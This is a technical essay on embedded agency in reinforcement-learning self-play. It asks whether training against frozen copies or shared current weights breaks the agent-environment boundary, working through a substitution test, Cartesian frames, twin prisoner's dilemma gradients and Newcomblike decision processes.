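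To see whether this breaks the boundary between agent and environment, we need an exact definition of that boundary. Lewandowski and colleagues offer one for an agent that exists entirely inside its world. They treat the world as a universal computer that follows local rules, and their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. With this rule, the grid can run any computer program, so in principle it can run an agent.

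Such an agent is what they call an *embedded automaton*. It consists of three regions of the world and two functions:

$$\mathcal{A}=(\Omega|_X,\;\Omega|_Y,\;\Omega|_\Theta,\;u,\;\pi)$$

The regions hold the agent's inputs (*X*), outputs (*Y*) and internal state (Θ). At each step the agent receives an input *x*, produces an output *y* = π(*x*; θ) and changes its internal state to θ′ = *u*(*x*; θ). Lewandowski and colleagues relate this to reinforcement learning by treating the internal state as the network's weights and *u* as the learning rule, so their agent is the learner, meaning the weights plus the update rule.

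Their Proposition 2 states when such an agent has a clean boundary. For any region of the world, there is a surrounding region whose contents, together with its own, determine what it will contain *k* steps later. In the Game of Life with *k* = 1, this is the ring of neighbouring cells. The condition is that for some *k* the surrounding region of the agent's internal state is the same as its input region:

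$$b^k(\Theta)=X$$

The condition is that nothing outside the agent affects its internal state over those *k* steps except through its inputs. If it holds, the agent faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, an ordinary decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state, and its behaviour is equivalent to that of a policy with a memory. So an agent can be made of the same material as its world and governed by the same rules, and still face an ordinary decision problem.

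Snapshotting appears to meet this condition. On an ordinary computer, saving the weights reads them without changing them. The snapshot affects the learner only by playing against it, and the snapshot's moves reach the learner as observations and rewards. The learner's next weights still depend only on its present weights and inputs.

However, the condition concerns what flows into the agent, and copying the weights is a flow outwards. Proposition 2 can accommodate this flow because, in Lewandowski and colleagues' proof, the environment's state is the state of the entire world, including the cells that hold the agent. The next state can so depend directly on the learner's weights. If we count only the world outside the agent's cells as environment, the two learners with identical moves become a counterexample. The same outside world and the same moves can lead to different outside worlds,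 depending on weights that are no longer in the state. The proposition therefore preserves the ordinary decision problem, but it doesn't make the agent separate from its environment.

OpenAI Five broke the condition on inputs, mostly in ways unrelated to self-play. Its engineers carried out more than twenty operations on the network that Berner and colleagues call "surgery", changing its weights and structure so that training could continue after the game or the code had changed. They also adjusted the learning rate by hand in the days before a tournament in August 2018. These changes reached the learner without passing through its observations or rewards. A frozen copy can do the same when engineers load its saved weights back into the learner to undo a stretch of training. Berner and colleagues mention such reverts, along with restarts, as a reason why 180 days of training took ten months.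 The copy then serves as a backup rather than an opponent.

There is a natural way to restore the boundary for the outward flow, which is to count copying as one more output. In the notation of Lewandowski and colleagues, we replace the output function with

$$\pi'(x;\theta)=(\pi(x;\theta),\,\theta)$$

so that the agent puts out a move and its weights together, and the training program uses the weights only when it is time to save a snapshot. Their definition allows this, since it sets no limit on what an output function may compute. The agent once again affects the rest of the world only through its outputs, although one of its output channels is now very wide.

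A fair objection to this reply is that if any influence an agent has on the world can be relabelled as an output, then every agent has a clean boundary, and the difference between Alexei and Emmy disappears. For example, a robot warms the air around it, and we could list that heat among its outputs. The relabelling is more convincing for snapshots, because we can specify exactly what the program copies and when. Demski and Garrabrant describe embedded agents as lacking *well-defined* channels, and a scheduled copy of a known list of numbers is about as well defined as a channel can be.

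The weights are still an odd sort of action. AIXI chooses each action by comparing the rewards that would follow from the alternatives, but a learner never compares the snapshots it might put out, and the training program decides when to save one. If an action must be something an agent selects for its consequences, then copying the weights is not an action, and the learner does not meet the dualistic definition. I think the learner is better described as having a clean boundary and an output it does not control.

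The weight-copying argument is strongest when "learner" means the weights plus the update rule, because only that meaning gives the learner a definite boundary for the copied weights to cross. The argument doesn't apply when "learner" means the policy in one game, since a saved copy matters only in later games. When it means the weights over the course of training, the copy stays within the agent, since the snapshot is one of the learner's own stages.

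## What are the reasons for saying that a frozen copy leaves the boundary intact?

The main reason is that the learner would learn the same things from any opponent that chose its moves with the same probabilities as the frozen copy. The opponent's origin therefore makes no difference to the games, the rewards or the changes in the learner's weights.

### The substitution test

Take a learner with weights θ that is playing a snapshot, and replace the snapshot with a lookup table. For every position, including whatever the snapshot would remember of the game so far, the table lists the probability of each move the snapshot might make. A random number generator then picks the move. The probability that a game runs through a particular sequence of positions and moves is

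$$\Pr(\text{game})=\Pr(s_1)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\mu(b_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,b_t)$$

where π is the learner's policy, μ is the opponent's and P stands for the rules of the game. The opponent enters this product only through μ, and the table has the same μ as the snapshot, so every possible game is exactly as likely as before. The same holds for the rewards, which depend only on what happens in the game. The update rule works from the learner's current weights, its own auxiliary quantities and the record of the games, so the new weights also have the same distribution as before. The argument then applies to the next batch of games, and to every batch until the opponent pool changes.

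The substitution test goes further than the reduction to a one-player problem, which shows only that the best policies are the same in both cases. The test covers the whole course of learning, including the learner's mistakes.

Nobody could build such a table for a sizable game. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained simulated robot arms against a pool of up to 25 opponents with frozen weights. At each step the learner received 40 numbers and output two, which set the target position of its mallet. A table that rounded each of the 40 numbers to one of ten levels would need up to 10⁴⁰ rows. But the table is only a way to replace the frozen copy with an opponent that isn't derived from the learner, and an unrelated network that behaved the same way would serve just as well.

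In Orsula's training method, the learner works in much the same way whoever the opponent is. Four of its 40 input numbers gave the present and previous position of the opponent's mallet, and most of the rest described the puck and the learner's own arm. From these the system learned a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and the policy practised on one-second sequences that this model predicted. The same model therefore had to learn both the opponent's habits and the movement of the puck.

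In a later stage, Orsula trained a new agent from scratch against a pool of 25 opponents: a baseline program from the competition's organizers and eight saved models of each of three earlier agents. None of these was a copy of the new agent. Copies could enter the pool only later, when the program replaced a randomly chosen member with a newly saved model. The learning algorithm was the same whether the opponents were copies of the agent or other programs.

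The test requires that the learner get nothing from the opponent except the effects of its moves. The substitution still works for AlphaStar, even though its training seems to break this condition by letting the part of the network that predicted the winner use the opponent's observations. A table playing in the snapshot's place would have the same observations. The substitution would fail if the training program passed the snapshot's internal calculations to the learner, because a table has none.

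### Who changes the weights

Many update rules are elaborations of the *policy gradient*, which after a game with total reward *G* changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,G\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

η is a small step size, and each gradient is the direction of weight change that makes the move *aₜ* more likely. A positive *G* makes all the learner's moves in that game more likely, and a negative *G* makes them less likely.

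The formula comes from the logarithm of a game's probability. The logarithm turns a long product into a sum, with separate terms for the learner's moves, the opponent's moves and the rules. Only the learner's terms contain θ, so the others disappear on differentiation. This is true even just after a save, when the snapshot's weights equal the learner's, because the snapshot's weights are constants in the calculation, like the size of the air-hockey table.

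The calculation also leaves out the learner's effect on its later opponents. Let R(θ, φ) be the expected reward of weights θ against frozen weights φ, and suppose that each generation plays only the latest snapshot. Generation *k* trains to increase R(θₖ, θₖ₋₁), and its final weights then become the opponent in R(θₖ₊₁, θₖ). To maximize reward over both generations, training would have to follow at least

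$$\frac{\partial R(\theta_k,\theta_{k-1})}{\partial \theta_k}+\frac{\partial R(\theta_{k+1},\theta_k)}{\partial \theta_k}$$

Self-play with frozen copies computes only the term on the left. The term on the right would push generation *k* towards being easy to beat, like the sumo wrestler that was clumsy on purpose. Ignoring the learner's upcoming change can be harmful when both players share the same current weights, but it does no harm in the current games against a frozen copy, because the copy doesn't change during them.

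On this view, the policy is on one side of the boundary during a game, and the update rule changes it only between games. OpenAI Five's weights changed during games, but the same description applies to each stretch of play between updates.

### Scoring the learner on the four marks

Demski and Garrabrant's four marks of an embedded agent give a more detailed way to judge the case, and the result depends on what "the learner" means.

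| Mark | The policy in one game | The weights over training | The weights plus the update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No well-defined channels | Not met: positions come in, moves go out, and the snapshot responds to nothing else. | Partly met: earlier stages of the learner are on the far side of the channels. | Not met, if the scheduled copying of weights counts as an output. |
| Smaller than its environment | Met only with a pool: a single snapshot is the same size as the policy. | Not met by the opponents alone: each snapshot is just one stage of the whole sequence. | Met with a pool: 25 snapshots hold 25 times as many weights as the learner. |
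| Reasons about itself and improves itself | Not met: the weights stay fixed, and no reward depends on a model of them. | Partly met: later stages may play better, but the update rule produces the improvement. | Partly met: the learner changes itself but needs no model of what it is changing. |
| Parts like those of the environment | Met: both players are networks of the same design. | Met: the opponents are the learner's own earlier stages. | Partly met: the snapshots contain weights like the learner's but no update rule. |

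The learner has less to cope with than the size of its opponent pool suggests. Each of Orsula's models had 9.7 million adjustable weights, so a pool of 25 such models would hold about 243 million. Demski and Garrabrant care about size because an agent that works by ruling out possible worlds needs to store at least one accurate description of the real one. The five-step loop does not work by ruling out worlds. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's three probabilities mattered, however many weights produced them.

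The substitution test helps to show which scores depend on the opponent's being a copy. Suppose we replace the snapshots with tables and take "the learner" to mean the policy in one game. The channels are as clean as before, and the policy reasons about itself as much as before. The environment grows, since a complete table is far larger than a network. Only the score for likeness of parts falls, because a table is not built like a network. Demski and Garrabrant count likeness of parts as a complication because it lets Emmy think about herself, and because parts of her might come to work against her. A frozen opponent that shares the learner's design has neither effect during a game.

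### Can we put the boundary wherever we like?

One objection is that a boundary can always be redrawn, so the claim that self-play leaves it intact may mean only that someone has drawn it in a convenient place.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) supports the premise with the example of reinforcement learning programs that learn video games from a shrunken image of the screen. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. The learning algorithm behaves identically either way, but quantities such as the value of the best policy in each state can differ.

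Jiang gives an example with two equally common situations and only one available action. One situation gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. The learner cannot tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the environment has merged the situations, the prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the learner has merged them, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 every time, and the same kind of theorem guarantees only −0.5, although the learner's actual average reward is 0.5 in both cases.

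*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) claims more generally that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries. It cites Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, and a 2020 essay by Anna Harutyunyan, which notes that we could draw the boundary with the stick inside or outside. The paper also argues that whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A snapshot responds to what the learner does, so it adapts if any difference in its moves counts, but not if only a change in its way of responding counts. So whether the snapshot is another agent or a piece of equipment may also depend on how we choose to describe it.

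*Cartesian frames* make such choices explicit. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of acts *A*, a set of environment states *E* and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair:

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot: A\times E\to W$$

We can write a frame as a matrix with a row for each act and a column for each environment state. The same worlds allow many frames. *Internalizing* moves a choice from the environment to the agent, and *externalizing* moves one the other way. For example, we can treat a whole team as one agent, or treat one player as the agent and the teammates as part of the environment.

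If we treat the snapshot's moves in rock-paper-scissors as the agent's own, the agent chooses for both players and has nine acts and no opponent. If we add the two players' rewards, the total is zero for all nine acts, so the agent has nothing to maximize. If we count only the learner's reward, one best act is to play paper while making the snapshot play rock. Training could never find this act, because the update rule has no effect on the snapshot.

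The frame with nine acts is a legitimate description, but it cannot explain what training does. The useful boundary encloses whatever the update rule adjusts. The frozen copy lies outside this boundary and affects the learner only through its moves. This is a substantive claim because it would be false if, for instance, a single update changed both players.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, would drop the idea of a clean boundary altogether. They argue that it depends on the Markov assumption, that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Where this assumption fails, they say, an agent can not only move through a fixed set of states but also rearrange its surroundings, as people do when they tidy a desk before work or write things in a notebook.

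The Markov assumption holds when the learner trains against a fixed pool of frozen copies, though part of the state is hidden from it. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that models with a hidden state fully separate agent from environment, and this is one of their complaints about such models. Their argument does apply to self-play once the learner's changes start to produce new opponents.

A boundary might also move as the agent learns. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can evolve as an agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. If a robot's feint always makes a particular snapshot brace, the robot could treat the bracing as one of its own actions. It could do the same with any equally predictable opponent, copy or not.

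### What if the learner recognizes its opponent?

A learner might work out that its opponent resembles it and use this to predict the opponent's moves. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors it remembers its own old mix of moves and knows that its opponent is a snapshot from that period. It can then play paper from the first round, without trial and error, and earn 0.3 on average.

This knowledge is useful as information about μ. If a table with the same probabilities replaced the snapshot, the learner would guess just as accurately and earn the same 0.3. Knowing that an opponent is a former self is like knowing which school a chess player trained at. It helps you predict the other player's moves but gives you no control over them.

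A frozen copy can also resemble the learner less than it appears to. During training, Orsula added noise to the learner's observations and actions and sometimes hid the puck from it, but did neither to the opponents. Even a newly made copy would therefore have played differently from the learner.

An ideal agent could in principle use its resemblance to the snapshot to predict what the snapshot will do. AIXI assumes that its policy is separate from its environment. That would be correct about control, since nothing the learner does now will change the snapshot, but it would ignore what the learner's own habits reveal about the snapshot's. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, Joint AIXI, whose beliefs cover both its actions and its observations, so that each can be evidence about the other. Meulemans and colleagues stress that this variant is there to illustrate failures rather than to solve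 the problem. For example, it fails to learn some sequences that an adversary has chosen.

If a trained network reasoned in this way, it would be embedded in reasoning to some extent. But the substitution test implies that training against the table would have been equally likely to produce the same network, including any representation it had of itself. So frozen copies cannot encourage a learner to model itself more than unrelated opponents with the same behaviour would. This leaves open whether opponents with that behaviour encourage self-modelling at all.

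### Would a robot pass the same test?

The substitution test may count too many agents as not embedded. A robot vacuum cleaner learning its way around a living room would learn the same things from a simulator that gave its sensors exactly the same readings. It would therefore pass the test and count as not embedded, though it is plainly a physical object in a room.

But the simulator reproduces only what reaches the robot through its sensors. It cannot reproduce a child pulling out the battery, or heat corrupting the robot's memory. A real room can act directly on the robot's insides, as Emmy's world can act on hers. A snapshot cannot act on the learner this way, because the training software only lets it choose moves.

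The reply limits the test to one part of the environment at a time. A learner can pass with respect to its opponent and fail with respect to the computer that runs it, since a hardware fault could change its weights without any move in any game. The test therefore can't show that a learner is not embedded at all, but it does show that having a frozen copy as an opponent doesn't make the learner embedded in any way that other running programs aren't.

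Demski and Garrabrant's two identical robots are a harder case. Suppose a puppet replaces one of them and makes the same movements that robot would have made. Nothing that actually happens changes. But if the remaining robot had decided differently, its twin would have done so too, and the puppet would not. A sound test must therefore compare all the choices the agent could make, not just the one it makes.

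Garrabrant and colleagues make this comparison precise. They treat two environment states as duplicates if every act has the same outcome in both, and they call two frames *biextensionally equivalent* if the frames match once all duplicates are removed. The twin and the puppet are not duplicates, but a frozen snapshot and its table are, as long as the outcomes include only the present games. Each move the learner can try has the same prospects against the snapshot as against the table.

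### What happens when the pool is refreshed?

The equivalence can fail if we also count later games. If the learner settles on a single move against the snapshot that plays rock half the time, the training program might then save the learner as the next opponent, or it might instead load an all-paper player recorded in an earlier run. The table gives the learner's current reward and its next opponent.

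| Learner settles on | Program saves the learner | Program loads the recorded player |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.1, then a rock player | −0.1, then a paper player |
| Paper | +0.3, then a paper player | +0.3, then a paper player |
| Scissors | −0.2, then a scissors player | −0.2, then a paper player |

If an outcome includes only the present reward, the two columns are duplicates. If it also includes the next opponent, they differ in every row except the one for paper. Garrabrant and colleagues show the same effect with snacks. Two situations that differ only in whether the available fruit is an apple or an orange are duplicates if we record only how much the agent enjoys its snack, but distinct if we record which fruit it gets.

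A learner that trains successfully will settle on paper, so both programs would produce the same history. The histories could match for a whole run. If someone recorded every opponent from one run, then repeated the run with the same random numbers and loaded the opponents from the file, the second learner would go through exactly the same weights as the first. Its opponents would be identical to its past selves, but its learning would not have influenced them.

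Training against a frozen copy differs from training against a table of the copy's moves only in what would have happened if the learner had turned out differently. That difference limits the case for an intact boundary, and how much depends on what "the learner" means. If it means the policy in one game, the case holds fully, because the opponent already exists and every possible move has the same consequences against the copy as against the table. If it means the weights plus the update rule, the case holds as long as the pool of copies and the chance of drawing each one stay fixed. If it means the weights over the whole of training, the case is weaker, because later opponents depend on what the learner becomes, and a table made in advance would match them only if its maker already knew how training would go.

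## Does it matter if both players use the same current weights?

Sharing current weights makes little difference by itself. In mirror self-play, the usual update rule still treats the opponent as part of the environment, just as it treats a frozen copy. Using one player's reward to adjust both players' moves matters much more, because training can then lead to the opposite behaviour. Go and rock-paper-scissors can't be used to test this, since one side's gain is the other's loss. A better test is a game in which both copies could do well together.

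### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In a *twin prisoner's dilemma*, the players are two copies of one agent.

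Suppose the learner cooperates with probability *p* and its opponent with probability *q*, and they choose independently. The learner's expected payoff is

$$J(p,q)=3pq+5(1-p)q+(1-p)(1-q)=1-p+4q-pq$$

and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=-1-q,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=4-p$$

If both players cooperate half the time, the learner's expected payoff is 2.25. The slope of that payoff is −1.5 in the learner's own probability of cooperating, *p*, and +3.5 in its opponent's, *q*. If the two probabilities rise together, the slopes add to +2. A learner that controls only *p* should therefore cooperate less, while one that controls both *p* and *q* should cooperate more.

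### Three training signals

To simplify the policy gradient arithmetic, suppose the learner's only weight is *p* itself. At *p* = 0.5, the gradient of the log-probability is +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. The four possible outcomes are equally likely.

| Learner, copy | Learner's reward | Reward × gradient of learner's move | Reward × gradient of copy's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | +6 | +6 |
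| Cooperates, defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects, cooperates | 5 | −10 | +10 |
| Defects, defects | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | 2.25 | −1.5 | +3.5 |

The last two averages are the slopes of *J*. Training signals differ in which of these products they use. Let *G*₁ and *G*₂ be the rewards of the learner and the copy, and *a* and *b* their moves.

| Training signal | Update is proportional to | Average at *p* = 0.5 |
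|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | *G*₁∇log π(*a*) | −1.5 |
| Mirror self-play, per-player credit | *G*₁∇log π(*a*) + *G*₂∇log π(*b*) | −3 |
| Mirror self-play, joint credit | *G*₁∇log π(*a*) + *G*₁∇log π(*b*) | +2 |

With *per-player credit*, training uses each player's reward to adjust only that player's moves. Each side contributes −1.5, so the learner gets twice the data but updates in the same direction as it would against a frozen copy. With *joint credit*, training uses the learner's reward to adjust both players' moves, and the learner becomes more cooperative.

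These directions hold for every value of *p*. Per-player credit keeps lowering *p* until both players always defect and earn 1 each. Under joint credit the slope is 3 − 2*p*, which is always positive, so both players end up cooperating and earn 3 each.

Recent work that trains language models by self-play uses per-player credit. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a single model plays both sides of two-player text games. *Stratagem* (2026) writes out the update as

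$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}}A_i\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

where 𝒯ᵢ is the set of player *i*'s turns and *Aᵢ* is that player's reward minus a running average for its role. The roles need separate averages because the player who moves first often has an advantage. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, let each player take a turn as the learner, with the opponent's actions "held fixed as part of the environment". They compute no gradient through the copy, although it has the same weights as the learner. After an earlier training stage on a larger model's games, self-play of this kind raised a small model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 62.5 to 64.9.

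A current copy still passes the substitution test within a single update, but someone would have to rewrite the lookup table after every update. Mirror self-play with per-player credit is in effect self-play against a frozen copy that the program replaces after each update.

The boundary between agent and environment is harder to justify when both players use the current weights than when one is an older snapshot. If the boundary encloses whatever the update rule adjusts, it now includes both players, because one update changes both. Per-player credit still computes that update as if it changed only one of them.

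These calculations also assume that the two copies choose independently. Shared weights don't guarantee that their moves will match. Suppose instead that both copies used the same random numbers and so always made the same move. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection could occur, and the learner's own side of the game would give an average update of (6 − 2)/2 = +2. The learner would learn to cooperate without any gradient passing through the copy. This case is closer to Demski and Garrabrant's two identical robots, whose decisions always agree.

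*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports the same effect in an older experiment, which simulated underwater robots that had to decide whether to repair leaking oil wells. With the experiment's payoffs, repairing is better if the other party's choice matches the robot's more than 75% of the time. A simple learner chose to repair when the probability of a match was very high, chose not to when it was near zero, and acted randomly when it was around 75%.

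### What the learner loses by ignoring its own update

Suppose *p* starts at 0.5 and each update moves it by one tenth of the slope. A learner that follows its own slope of −1.5 drops to 0.35, and one that follows the joint slope of +2 rises to 0.7. The table shows how each new policy does against an opponent that stayed at 0.5 and against a copy that changed too.

| Learner's new policy | Payoff if the opponent stays at 0.5 | Payoff if the copy changes too |
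|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5, no update | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| *p* = 0.35, own slope | 2.475 | 1.9275 |
| *p* = 0.7, joint slope | 1.95 | 2.61 |

Lowering *p* to 0.35 would raise the learner's payoff by 0.225 if the opponent didn't change. In mirror self-play, the copy also becomes less cooperative, which lowers the learner's payoff by 0.5475 and leaves it worse off than before. The next update lowers *p* again because it treats the opponent as fixed, and defecting still looks better under that assumption.

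With a snapshot, the learner does earn 2.475 at first, and its payoff falls only when the program next refreshes the opponent. If the program waits longer, the learner can stop cooperating altogether and earn 3 per game from the half-cooperative snapshot. Once the program replaces that snapshot with a copy of the learner, both players defect and the payoff drops to 1. The learner can't recover then, because cooperating with a copy that always defects only lowers its payoff.

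Joint credit also has a drawback. The more cooperative learner earns only 1.95 against its half-cooperative former self, and a learner that always cooperates earns nothing against an unrelated program that always defects. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) use joint credit as one part of their training method to encourage an agent to cooperate with itself. They don't consider joint credit enough in repeated games, where they want agents to cooperate conditionally so that others have a reason to cooperate in return.

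### Is the learner cooperating with itself or sharing its reward?

We can describe joint credit without saying that the learner controls both players. Because the game is symmetric, the copy's cooperation helps the learner exactly as much as the learner's cooperation helps the copy. The +3.5 in the table is therefore also the effect of the learner's move on its opponent's reward. Adding it to −1.5 gives the slope for a learner that controls one player and receives both players' rewards:

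$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\big[J(p,q)+J(q,p)\big]=3-2q$$

Aghajohari and colleagues prove this equivalence for symmetric games in general. Their result concerns two players with the same weights, but the formula for the prisoner's dilemma also applies when the opponent is a snapshot. The formula gives +2 against a fresh copy and at least +1 against any other opponent, so a learner that receives both rewards always learns to cooperate. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern with their robots, which did not repair the wells when each received only its own payoff but did when each received the sum.

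If a trained system cooperates with its copies, we can't infer that it treats them as itself. Its training may simply have rewarded it for its opponent's gains. It could learn the same behaviour by playing against a lookup table, provided that the program added the table's score to its own. Even with a gradient through both copies, the learner need not predict what its copy will do or represent that they share weights. The update rule produces the cooperation, so the learner is not yet reasoning as an embedded agent.

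### Why joint credit teaches nothing in Go

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy that plays itself breaks even on average, so J(p, p) is 0 for every *p* and its gradient is always zero. For example, the earlier player chose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it shifts slightly towards paper against a fixed opponent, its expected payoff rises at a rate of 0.3. If the copy makes the same shift, the learner's payoff also falls at a rate of 0.3, which cancels the gain.

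The opposite extreme is a game in which both players always receive the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a coordination game with two moves, *a* and *b*. Each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. The table shows the slopes for this game and the prisoner's dilemma at a 50:50 mix, and for rock-paper-scissors at the mix above.

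| Game and change | Learner changes alone | Copy changes alone | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, more paper | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Coordination game, more *a* | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, more cooperation | −1.5 | +3.5 | +2 |

In the coordination game, joint credit points the same way as a player's own credit and is twice as strong. This is true of every symmetric game with a common payoff, because a change by either player has the same effect on that payoff. The two signals can point in opposite directions only in games of mixed interests. Self-play's successes in purely competitive and purely cooperative games therefore give no evidence of how the choice between the two signals affects cooperation.

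The zero for rock-paper-scissors is an average over many games, so the weights still drift at random. If the learner's paper beats the copy's rock, for example, joint credit gives both moves the learner's reward of +1 and makes both more likely. The drift disappears if the program also credits both moves with the copy's reward of −1. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO, an update rule that scores a model's responses relative to others in the same group. If each response supplies a strategy for both players and the program scores it in both roles within one group, the learning signal is exactly zero every time. The two players' average reward is always zero, so Li and colleagues define a separate objective for each player to avoid the problem.

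### Environments that respond to the policy

Bell and colleagues study *Newcomblike decision processes*, in which the reward can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the state and action. In their example, other drivers cut in front of self-driving cars more often because the cars are known to be careful, even on occasions when a particular car would not have given way.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which you can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both gets you $1,000 more, but people the predictor expects to take both find the opaque box empty.

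A twin prisoner's dilemma in mirror self-play is a process of this kind. If the policy cooperates with probability *p*, so does the copy, and the expected rewards are

$$R(\text{cooperate},p)=3p,\qquad R(\text{defect},p)=1+4p$$

For any given policy, defecting gives 1 + *p* more reward than cooperating, yet the best policy is to always cooperate. When the opponent is a snapshot, a fixed *q* replaces *p* in both formulas, so the learner again faces an ordinary one-player problem until the next refresh.

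Sharing current weights changes the learner's situation. Any change to the policy changes the opponent directly, without waiting for a refresh, so the learner does not fit Everitt, Leike and Hutter's dualistic model. The learner's situation is embedded in a stronger sense than with frozen copies, although the usual update rule does not account for this.

Bell and colleagues ask which policies *value-based* learners end up with in such environments. These learners estimate the future reward for each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it might take is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only constant defection qualifies. An agent that always cooperates earns 3, but it would earn 5 by defecting once while its copy continued to cooperate.

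The main theorem of "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" assumes that, in the long run, the learner chooses only the actions with the highest estimated values, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Under these assumptions, any policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable. A value-based learner that keeps exploring can therefore never settle on cooperating with its copy.

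A learner that stops exploring might cooperate by luck. If its estimates are accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, the theorem guarantees only *weak ratifiability*, which means that all the actions the policy takes are equally good. Any policy that always makes the same move meets this condition. A learner that stopped defecting early, after a few bad results, could keep cooperating because it never found out what reward defecting would bring.

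The same condition applies to frozen copies. Bell and colleagues note that if the opponent follows the learner's own policy in a symmetric game, the policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it, meaning that the policy is a best reply to itself. If each generation finds the best reply to the latest snapshot and the series settles on one policy, that policy must also be a best reply to itself. Updating the opponent less often therefore cannot make training settle on constant cooperation.

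Bell and colleagues also show that a learner may never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, you choose between two cities, knowing that Death has already gone to the one where he predicts you will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't converge to that policy. They also construct a three-action problem where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often. Some learners whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates move away from that policy.

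One of Bell and colleagues' examples is a form of mirror self-play. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same move probabilities, and the payoffs are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In simulations, the learner cycled through the three moves, and the cycles grew longer and longer, much as they do across generations in fictitious play. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learner never converges, but they have no proof.

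Their theorems cover value-based learners but not policy-gradient methods, which they leave to future work. The twin prisoner's dilemma doesn't need a general theorem, because the slope under per-player credit is negative at every *p*. It remains to be shown how far the result extends to other games.

Later work tries to build learners that do better. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that holds a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. It takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. They call the agent a proof of concept, and it handles only problems with a single state, unlike the networks that learn Go. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, take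 a related approach, in which the environment simulates the agent and responds to what it would do. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments.

### Teams that share a policy

Shared weights cause less trouble in games with a common payoff. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that if all members of a team use the same strategy, and no small change to that shared strategy improves the team's payoff, then no single member can improve it by switching strategy alone, however large the switch.

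The proof is by contradiction. Assume that no small change shared by all members would help the team, but that one member could help it by switching alone to some move. Now suppose every member shifts a tiny probability ε towards that move. The chance that exactly one member's move changes is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the benefit from single changes outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones, so the shared change would help the team, which contradicts the assumption.

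A program that has reached such a point therefore gains nothing by freezing all but one of the copies and training the last one further. To improve, at least two copies would have to change in different ways. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two taxis that can each serve either a group going home or a group going to work. The team scores 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both taxis must follow the same strategy, the best one is for each to toss a coin, which averages 1.5. If one taxi tosses a coin, the team averages 1.5 whatever the other does.

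The coin-tossing solution is fragile because if one taxi begins to favour home, the other should always drive to work. Training against frozen copies can trigger this switch. Suppose a snapshot drives to work 40% of the time. The learner's exact best reply is to drive to work every time, which earns an average of 1.6. Once the program saves that learner as the next opponent, both taxis drive to work and the team earns 1. The next generation learns to drive home, and the cycle continues. Mirror self-play with small updates moves towards the coin toss instead, because each small lean towards one destination makes the other more attractive. With per-player credit, the average update is the same against a current copy as against a fresh snapshot, but the two methods can still reach different policies if the program rarely refreshes the snapshot.

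Emmons and colleagues generated random team games and found that the best shared strategy involved randomizing, and so was unstable in this sense, in 36% to 60% of them, depending on the games' size. They excluded the prisoner's dilemma because giving both players the same payoff would remove the conflict that defines it.

### One player who forgets

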